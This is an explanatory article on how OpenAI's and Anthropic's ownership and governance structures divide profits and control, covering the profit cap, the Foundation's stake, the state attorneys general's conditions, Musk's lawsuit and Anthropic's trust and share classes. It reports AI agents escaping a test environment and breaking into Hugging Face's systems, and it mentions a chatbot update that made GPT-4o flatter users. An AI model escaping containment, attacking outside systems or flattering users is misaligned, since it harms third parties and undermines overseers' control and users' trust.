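The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the value of the company's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That requires growth of about 17 percent a year. The condition is reported in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee. OpenAI described the extra stake as significant but did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers.

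Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) noted that Taylor gave no period for spending the Foundation's $25 billion commitment. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times on the Foundation's first tax filing since the change. At the end of 2025 the Foundation had $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, probably the warrant. It had given away about $41 million that year, less than 0.2 percent of the commitment. That figure is a poor guide to its plans, because the Foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million and got its stake in October. In May 2026 it pledged $250 million to help workers and economies cope with AI, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026). Most of its wealth is still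 stock in OpenAI, which has not yet gone public.

The Foundation's 26 percent stake can also shrink when OpenAI sells new shares to others. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public* still put the stake at roughly 26 percent in May 2026, after OpenAI had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. A round of that size would by itself cut a 26 percent stake to about 22 percent, so unless some arrangement protected the Foundation, the article's figure was probably the one from October.

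### Which arrangement gives the nonprofit more

A simple model shows when each arrangement pays the nonprofit more. The numbers are illustrative arithmetic and come from neither OpenAI nor its critics. Let V be everything the company ever pays out, and C the most that all the capped investors and employees together could receive. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets V − C once the others have received their maximum, and nothing before then. With 26 percent of the shares it gets 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when:

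V − C = 0.26V, which gives V = C / 0.74

Above that point, the nonprofit would receive more under the cap. OpenAI has not published C, but if it were $1 trillion, that point would be about $1.35 trillion.

| Total paid out (V) | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
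| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The shares are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but the cap is far better if it does extremely well, so the choice depends on how likely that is. If OpenAI ends up paying out either $0.5 trillion or $5 trillion, the cap gives the nonprofit more on average if the chance of the larger payout exceeds about 5 percent. In 2019, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. If the total value were even ten times what it owed them, the nonprofit would have received 90 percent of it under the cap.

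The model assumes that the nonprofit is paid last, but under the payout formula it starts to collect when the first investor reaches a limit, so the cap may give it more in the middle rows than the table suggests. The model also ignores a small direct stake, reportedly about 2 percent in 2023, that the nonprofit held in the old company. If new share sales have cut the Foundation's holding to 22 percent, the crossing point falls to about $1.28 trillion and its share of $5 trillion falls to $1.1 trillion. The warrant could increase the Foundation's holding, but matching the cap at $5 trillion would take a holding of 80 percent, and OpenAI would need to issue 2.7 new shares for every existing one to reach it.

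The shares have an advantage in timing, because the Foundation can sell them or borrow against them long before OpenAI makes a profit, while profits above the cap might have taken decades to arrive, if they arrived at all. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts the company's latest valuation close to the model's crossing point. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a valuation averages good and bad outcomes and discounts money that is years away, so the payouts that would justify $1.25 trillion today add up to more than that.

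The model's most important omission is that V may depend on the company's structure. If investors would have put less money into a capped company, the nonprofit's larger part would have come out of a smaller total. In the model, with C at $1 trillion, the capped company would need to pay out only $2.3 trillion to give the nonprofit as much as its shares would earn from $5 trillion.

### Why OpenAI dropped the cap, and what critics replied

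OpenAI changed its structure mainly to raise capital. In December 2024 it said that investors providing the amount it now needed wanted conventional shares. Fortune reported that the October 2025 deal lifted a fundraising restriction dating from the 2019 partnership with Microsoft. Taylor added that the new structure was simpler and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". In his May 2025 letter to staff, Altman argued that a cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors.

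Altman's argument is weak for the first-round investors and stronger for the later ones. If competition keeps AI profits modest, no first-round investor will reach the limit of 100 times their investment, so keeping it costs them nothing. But a single-digit limit on money invested at a high valuation could matter even in an ordinary success, and a rival such as Anthropic could offer the same investors uncapped shares. OpenAI raised money under the cap for years and reached a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, though part of that round's funding was conditional on a restructuring. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much it could have raised afterwards with the cap in place.

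Not For Private Gain replied that OpenAI had promoted the cap as part of its charitable purpose, because the cap guaranteed that any outsized profits from AGI would benefit humanity. The signatories said they would be content if the shares and warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, based on the financial projections OpenAI had shown its investors. They thought this unlikely, and considered the change a loss for the public if the values didn't match. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the old caps and the terms of the warrant. The signatories acknowledged that the result was much better than the original plan of December 2024, under which the nonprofit would reportedly have received about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained 20 concessions by then.

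They also worried that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public, since it pays only if the shares rise tenfold by a deadline. The criticism is fair, but the cap had a similar flaw, except that it set no deadline. Under the old rules the nonprofit's main financial claim was worth nothing until investors had received their maximum, so it had even more to gain from an enormous success and less from a modest one.

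### Two other ways to share the gains

The Windfall Clause ties a company's obligation to the size of the world economy instead of to what each investor put in. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, while such profits are still improbable. Their provisional schedule works like income tax brackets:

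| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Part of the profit in that bracket the company donates |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next bracket and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion, or a little under 10 percent of its profit. World output today is well above $100 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing on roughly its first $100 billion of annual profit.

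The schedule is much gentler than OpenAI's cap, because a company under the clause always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, while an investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further profit. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted this because a company that still gains from earning more has less reason to evade the commitment. They also argued that directors could lawfully sign the clause. Courts judge a corporate decision by what the directors knew when they made it, and a 1 percent chance of owing such sums from 2060 onwards has an expected present cost of only about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the commitment to the stock options that Facebook granted Zuckerberg in 2005, which were modest at the time but later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

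*The Windfall Clause* concedes that taxing windfalls might be preferable overall, but argues that a clause requires only a company's agreement and can send money across borders. It says more tentatively that careful drafting could close some loopholes, but that the clause alone probably could not solve the problem of a company deliberately breaking its promise. OpenAI's experience shows another problem: a company can renegotiate its promise before it has to pay anything. In 2019 OpenAI had reserved the right to update its structure as the world changed.

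A month before its listing, Anthropic published *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which commits 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the initial 5 percent would be worth $50 billion. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups, such as workers displaced by AI, and that it will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

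How far the stake can grow depends on details that Anthropic had not published when it announced the fund. If each 50 percent rise is measured from the previous step, a tenfold rise in value contains five full steps, and the stake could reach 15 percent. If each is measured from the original baseline, the same tenfold rise contains 18 steps, and the stake could reach 41 percent. Either way, the board can decline to add anything.

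The fund is also less separate from the company than the OpenAI Foundation is from OpenAI. Anthropic wholly owns it and chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. As a result, Anthropic's management, not an independent charity's board, has final control of the money unless the fund's governance rules provide otherwise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares will go to public purposes, counting the fund, the co-founders' pledge to donate 80 percent of their equity, and a matching programme for employees. Much of that total comes from the founders' personal wealth. The article also quotes Musk's suggestion of "giving the shares directly to the public". The fund slightly reduces other investors' share of Anthropic, but their returns have no cap.

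### Money and model behaviour

A profit cap determines who receives the money, not how the model behaves. In April 2025, six months before the recapitalization, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Investors' returns were still capped then, but the cap gave nobody a reason to stop the update. Until a capped investor has received its maximum, it gains from extra revenue just as an ordinary shareholder does, and OpenAI was nowhere near paying anyone a maximum. A year later, it still expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and to have no positive cash flow until 2029, according to Outlook Business.

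*Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing AI's profits as a separate goal, with methods such as taxes and the Windfall Clause. None of these methods changes what a reward model scores highly or which version of a chatbot wins an A/B test. If Anthropic put half its shares into its fund, Claude would still answer users as it was trained to.

Caps might affect behaviour indirectly. Investors who have already received their maximum return have no financial reason to press for a risky release, and a lower cap makes gambling on enormous profits less attractive to everyone subject to it, including employees, whose returns OpenAI also capped. These effects would matter most at a company that was already very profitable, and OpenAI gave up its cap before reaching that point.

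Other terms of the 2019 deal dealt with conduct more directly than the cap did. Investors and employees signed papers, headed by a warning in a large purple box, accepting that the company's duty to its Charter came before their returns. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune that year that OpenAI would refuse to license a technology if doing so went against the mission. Both promises were independent of the cap. The cap also gave the nonprofit, which was supposed to supervise the company, its own interest in revenue, because it would have received every dollar above the limit.

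## How OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company and who can enforce its mission

The OpenAI Foundation owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI Group PBC, which would not be enough to control an ordinary company. It controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, whose holder alone can appoint the PBC's directors. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with no oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed the company to drop that plan and then made nonprofit control a condition of the recapitalization.

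California and Delaware both had a say in OpenAI's recapitalization because state attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that holds charitable assets in California. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the terms Rob Bonta agreed with OpenAI. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, after a year-long review for which she hired an investment bank to examine the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists her conditions, which are nearly the same as California's.

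### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation has the sole power to appoint PBC directors, but it shares the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain points out that the PBC's charter lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 26 percent, removing a director over its objection takes the votes of about nine-tenths of the other shares. At the October 2025 ownership split, that would have required Microsoft's support. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

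The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, amend its governance guidelines, or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. These rights last only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The attorney general can use that time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court, but he has no veto.

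The Foundation influences products most directly through its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter. He is not allowed to be a PBC director, but he can attend all the PBC's board and committee meetings. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC effectively gives the committee a right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

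### Nine directors on both boards

When OpenAI restructured, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this condition on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board.

Christiano helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings while he worked at OpenAI, and later founded the Alignment Research Center to study whether a model could threaten its makers. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, he also joined the Safety and Security Committee. When he was appointed, he wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI,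 was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Given these views, OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen him to reassure investors.

California and Delaware worded the condition differently. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair. Read strictly, this could mean someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, which Christiano was not. Delaware asked only for two directors who stay off the PBC's board. OpenAI Report Card, a consistently harsh assessment of the company published by campaigners in October 2026, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

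Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. As Foundation directors they owe their duties to the mission and the public, and as PBC directors they must usually weigh shareholders' returns as well. The Foundation has the power to dismiss PBC directors, but these nine would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

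A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the choice to a possible stock market debut in 2027. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner.

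The overlap is useful because directors who sit on both boards routinely see the company's plans and accounts, while a fully separate Foundation board would depend on what the company chose to tell it. But those directors are also the least likely to conclude that the PBC's board has failed.

### Which decisions must ignore profit

The central condition replaces the directors' balancing duty on safety and security issues. OpenAI's charter must require the PBC's directors to "consider only the Mission" on these issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. Not For Private Gain called this requirement critical.

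OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". Under the memorandum, the phrase includes every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role, and the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's authority in more detail, and the contract with the PBC should define its right of approval. OpenAI had published neither document by September 2026.

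Whether to release a model that can break into computer networks is clearly a safety and security decision. Subscription prices and, in most cases, the number of advertisements fall outside that category, so the ordinary balancing duty applies to them. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission.

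The flattering chatbot update falls between these cases. A model that encourages people to stop taking their medicine can injure them, and OpenAI separately promised in the memorandum to keep mitigating risks "to teens and others". The committee may also act below the company's risk thresholds, so OpenAI cannot argue that it has authority only over catastrophic dangers such as cyberattacks. On the other hand, OpenAI could treat a change of tone as a matter of product quality, and a committee of part-time directors will see few such changes unless somebody sends them up. Applying the memorandum's wording to common decisions gives roughly this result:

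| Decision | What PBC directors may weigh | What the Foundation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with dangerous abilities | Only the mission | Halt the release |
| Making a chatbot warmer or more flattering | Unclear | Halt it, if the committee treats it as a safety issue |
| Features that bring users back more often | Usually all interests | The same |
| Advertising and prices | All interests | Replace directors |
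| Lobbying | All interests | Replace directors |
| Selling the company | All interests | Refuse consent |

The rule also applies to directors, who make few of these decisions. Managers and engineers decide which version of a chatbot to test and how quickly to release it, and the memorandum does not bar them from considering revenue when they do. The mission-only rule applies to their work if the board writes it into company policy or the committee intervenes.

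### The first year

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported that experts and advocates had similar doubts and saw many ways the for-profit company could end up in charge. Weissman's claim was too sweeping even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days.

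Better evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. So the committee does use its powers, but he did not say which models it delayed or for how long. Committees rarely meet resistance to short delays, so a long one that made OpenAI miss a major launch would be a harder test of those powers.

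In July 2026 around 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack raised doubts about what the committee sees. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation but did not disclose whether the committee had known about the earlier escapes.

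Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI was potentially in breach of the mission-only rule, which forbids directors to weigh shareholders' financial interests. The incident shows poor judgment, but that does not prove a breach, because a director who thinks only of the mission can still underestimate a danger. Proving a breach would require records of what the board considered, and there may be none if the staff never put the question to the board.

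The coalition's complaint about staffing is stronger. It found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to support the committee, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. It could reverse this choice, because the PBC must provide, free of charge, the services and staff the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree over what that includes.

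Asked in court whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, Taylor said that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition took this as a sign of how OpenAI's leaders regard the Foundation. The remark is weak evidence on its own because he was answering a narrow question, but it fits the pattern of hiring.

Even so, Not For Private Gain had called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, though worse than the arrangement it replaced. Until 2025 the nonprofit managed the whole business, and Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The nonprofit now has no special right over AGI beyond its safety approvals and appointments. OpenAI must keep publishing its Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project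 and start assisting it if that project comes close to AGI first. The coalition notes that this promise is missing from the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

The coalition also suggested that if most Foundation directors are loyal primarily to the company, Class N's power to appoint the company's board mainly protects those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft and from hostile bidders.

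OpenAI maintains that its mission and structure are compatible. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told Bonta that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. It can now also point to two attorneys general who examined the deal and chose not to oppose it. Jennings said OpenAI's commitments reinforced the guardrails around the technology. Both offices had access to documents that critics have never seen, though Bonta's assent depends on the accuracy of the information OpenAI gave him.

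### Who can go to court

A user harmed by ChatGPT cannot enforce the memorandum, because it is an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general. The parties take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and Jennings's office identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

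The attorneys general can act when Foundation directors neglect their duties, for example by keeping a PBC director who undermines the mission or allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They have little basis for challenging a decision about advertising or a chatbot's tone. Their formal authority is narrower than it was when the nonprofit ran everything, but they now get more regular information. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and a committee of Foundation directors twice a year. The PBC must also publish a report on its mission at least annually. The first is due in late October 2026 and had not been published by early September.

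Enforcement depends on how the two offices use their powers. Voters in California and Delaware elect these officials, but the mission's beneficiaries live everywhere. California also has its own interest in the company. The memorandum's opening pages praise OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first condition keeps both headquarters in the state. Still, the threat of enforcement is real. OpenAI Report Card says that Bonta's office has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In October, the Federal Trade Commission served its own demands on OpenAI under consumer protection law, which applies regardless of the company's mission.

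The Foundation is also one of the few shareholders large enough to sue over the balancing duty while OpenAI remains private, but nine of its eleven directors would vote on whether to sue over decisions they had helped make.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million before leaving its board in 2018, tried another route by suing. He accused Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. A charitable trust arises when someone accepts money for a charitable purpose, and whoever holds the money must use it for that purpose. Musk argued that his donations had created such a trust and that the for-profit business breached it. He asked the court to undo the change of structure.

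The trial opened on 27 April 2026 in Oakland, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a jury of nine. The jury was advisory because Musk sought equitable remedies, which a judge decides. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that he had not sued within the fixed period the law allows after a harm. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk occurred before those dates. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's first billion dollars in 2019. The judge adopted the verdict.

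The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding promises or whether Microsoft helped it to, and no court has. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, explains that the verdict form told jurors to skip the merits of a claim once they had found it was filed too late. The verdict therefore supports neither side's account of the suit. OpenAI's lawyer, Bill Savitt, called it an after-the-fact contrivance and an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk replied that the only dispute was over when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

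Musk promised to appeal, but he could not yet do so in the usual way. Other claims by Musk and xAI, mostly about competition, were still pending, so the decision was not a final judgment. On 19 May he asked the judge to make the first part of the case final on its own. Months later, Mondaq reported that she had not done so and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. She had appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. Summer headlines about an appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerned a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

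### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission four days after the verdict. It announced the filing on 8 June because it expected a leak, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. The company had not decided when to list and said some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. In September, Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman had ruled out a listing that year. Later that month, Altman said OpenAI would not hurry to list until it could make "confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

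The draft was still confidential in November, when SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* still gave 2027 as the earliest publicly discussed date for a listing. OpenAI must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Until then, outsiders cannot read what it says about the Class N shares or the committee's contract. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that both will remain in place after a listing.

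Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The memorandum has no exception for a listed company, and OpenAI could sell shares to the public without giving buyers a vote on who joins the board. But new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake and weaken its ability to block a vote to remove directors. If its stake fell to 15 percent, opponents would need about 78 percent of the other shares to dismiss a director, down from 90 percent.

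As at Anthropic, a stock market listing would let much smaller shareholders bring a balancing suit. An investor who sued over money OpenAI lost by withholding a dangerous model would have a weak case, because the charter forbids directors to consider that loss. An investor who sued over advertising revenue the board turned down could at least appeal to the balancing duty, but Delaware's safe harbor would usually protect the directors.

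## How Anthropic's trust and founder share divide control

Anthropic separates the job of guarding its mission from that of running the business. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors but does not run the company. At OpenAI, nine people sit on both the board meant to guard the mission and the board that runs the business. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it created a single share that gives its seven co-founders more votes on general matters than all other shareholders combined. Founders who disagree with the trust may be able to abolish it with enough support.

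### A trust that serves a purpose

Anthropic built the trust because it thought the PBC form was not enough. It argued in 2023 that the form legally allows directors to weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to anyone outside the company for doing so. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", with the power to choose directors and no financial interest in the share price. An early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021. Anthropic revised the design before the committee was due to elect its first director in 2023.

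In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, a form allowed by Delaware law in which the trustees serve an aim instead. Morley and colleagues, who helped draft it, explain that this aim mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. They therefore have no duty to put humanity first, and they balance the same interests as the directors do, but without owning shares that might bias them. OpenAI's rule that safety decisions consider only its mission is stricter on paper.

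The trust agreement lets the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough enforce the trust's terms. It gives no such right to users or anyone else the technology might harm. At OpenAI, two state attorneys general can at least act for the public.

The trust is designed to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the original five after a year-long search. They included the head of the RAND Corporation (a policy research institute), the heads of two global health organizations, and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Sitting trustees now elect their successors, though they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. In January 2026 they appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino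 Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that the terms of two founding trustees had ended.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That seems fair given the backgrounds of the trustees named here, apart from Christiano's. People with experience in law and public health can judge whether a company follows its own procedures, but they would need technical help to dispute a claim that a new model is safe. The trustees can ask for that help, because their agreement with Anthropic entitles them to the information and resources the trust reasonably needs. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information.

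### The five classes of share

The cover of the October 2026 prospectus describes five classes of common stock. The public bought Class A, which carries one vote per share and a claim on the company's value. Class N, held mainly by strategic business partners, has the same financial rights but no general vote. Class N shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

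The other three classes carry votes or appointment powers but no financial rights. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E, which carries votes only on limited matters. The trust holds Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives it no other general vote. The co-founders hold Class F through a company called Founder LLC. Class F is a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

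The Class F share's votes grow with the number of Class A shares. If A is the number of Class A votes and F the number attached to the founders' share, then:

F = 0.501 × (F + A), which gives F ≈ 1.004 × A

The founders' share always carries slightly more votes than all Class A shares combined, however many more Anthropic sells. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports Anthropic's warning that these votes do not depend on the founders' economic stake and cannot be diluted.

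The founders' stake is small for the control they have. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei owned only about 2 percent of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings of 241 million to 245 million shares per co-founder, so the seven together own roughly 14 percent. The votes on those shares would bring the founders to about 57 percent of all votes, ignoring non-voting stock and unexercised options.

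Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority directs the Class F share. Four co-founders who own about 8 percent of Anthropic can therefore decide a general shareholder vote even if the other three and every outside investor oppose them. This arrangement still spreads power more widely than SpaceX's, which gives Musk sole control.

CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, citing The Information, reported in September 2026 that the founders' control would last only while at least three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares. If that control ended, the board would divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. Staggered terms are an old defence against hostile takeovers because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one meeting.

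### Who chooses the directors

The trust began in 2023 with the right to elect one of five directors, and its share of the board was to grow over time to a majority. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust now has four of the seven seats and the founders effectively control the other three.

| Seats | Who elects them now | After the founders' share ends |
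|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The trust, through Class T | The trust |
| 5 to 7 | All voting shareholders, so in practice a majority of the co-founders | Class A shareholders, with staggered terms |

In 2023 Anthropic gave investors from its third major funding round and later rounds their own board seat. According to NPR, those investors no longer have a separate right to that seat.

The trust has a majority of only one seat, so any limit on its choice for one of its four would matter a great deal. NPR counts all four as the trust's appointments, but Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust authority over these seats "generally", which leaves more room for exceptions. If a board committee had to approve one of the trust's nominees, for example, the trust and the founders would each fill three seats without its approval, and the committee could veto candidates for the deciding seat.

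Committee membership would matter in that case, and Anthropic has more freedom to choose committee members than most listed companies. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle board nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company because an independent trust elects most of its board. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder and Dario's sister, on the nominating and governance committee, which gives her a say in who joins the board.

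Under Delaware's usual rules, a merger or a change to the charter requires a board resolution and then a shareholder vote. If Anthropic's charter follows those rules, the founders cannot sell the company or drop its PBC status without a board majority's support, and the trust's directors cannot do either without the founders' votes.

### A dispute over a release

Anthropic created the trust for extreme events. One example it gave was ensuring that leaders carefully evaluate future models for catastrophic risk instead of racing to market. Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful new model. The trustees think the safety tests are incomplete and want a three-month delay, but all seven founders want to release the model now. The dispute could develop as follows.

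1. The trustees need to know about the plan in time. They can request information, and their share entitles them to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' account lists those actions, so the trustees may not get automatic notice of a model release.

2. They cannot order the delay themselves. They have to persuade the board, where the four directors they elected can outvote the other three. Those directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the trust, and may honestly disagree with the trustees. The board's safety and risk committee would probably look at the question. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

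3. If one of the four sides with the founders, the proposal fails by four votes to three. The trust can then remove that director and elect someone else. The founders cannot use the Class F share to stop this, because it has no vote on Class T directors. For the same reason, the trust cannot remove the three directors whom the founders control.

4. If the board votes for the delay, Dario Amodei has to carry it out. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has no power to dismiss him, but the board does. If he holds one of the three founder-controlled seats, he would remain a director even after losing his job as chief executive.

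5. The founders can then try to abolish the trust.

The trust should win up to the fifth step if it moves quickly enough. Finding and electing a new director takes longer than releasing a model, so a board that initially backed the founders might release the model before the trust could change the outcome. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can halt a release without replacing anyone.

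### How the trust could end

Until the listing, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described in 2023. The required majority rose as the trust gained power over the board. An online post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the terms were unpublished and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The complaint was reasonable, since a 60 percent threshold would protect the trust much less than a 95 percent one. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) was still reporting that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

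NPR gives a different rule for the listed company, under which dissolving the trust takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz, who wrote a close reading of the October filing, says instead that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders are necessary in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whose support the founders need.

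NPR's version is hard to take literally, because if the Class F share counted in the shareholder vote, the founders' approval would already supply a 50.1 percent majority. The requirement matters only if the count excludes that share or another group votes separately. That group is most likely employees, whose Class E shares have no financial value and exist only to vote on limited matters. This would fit Mowshowitz's reading, but it is an inference, and news reports describe the rule inconsistently.

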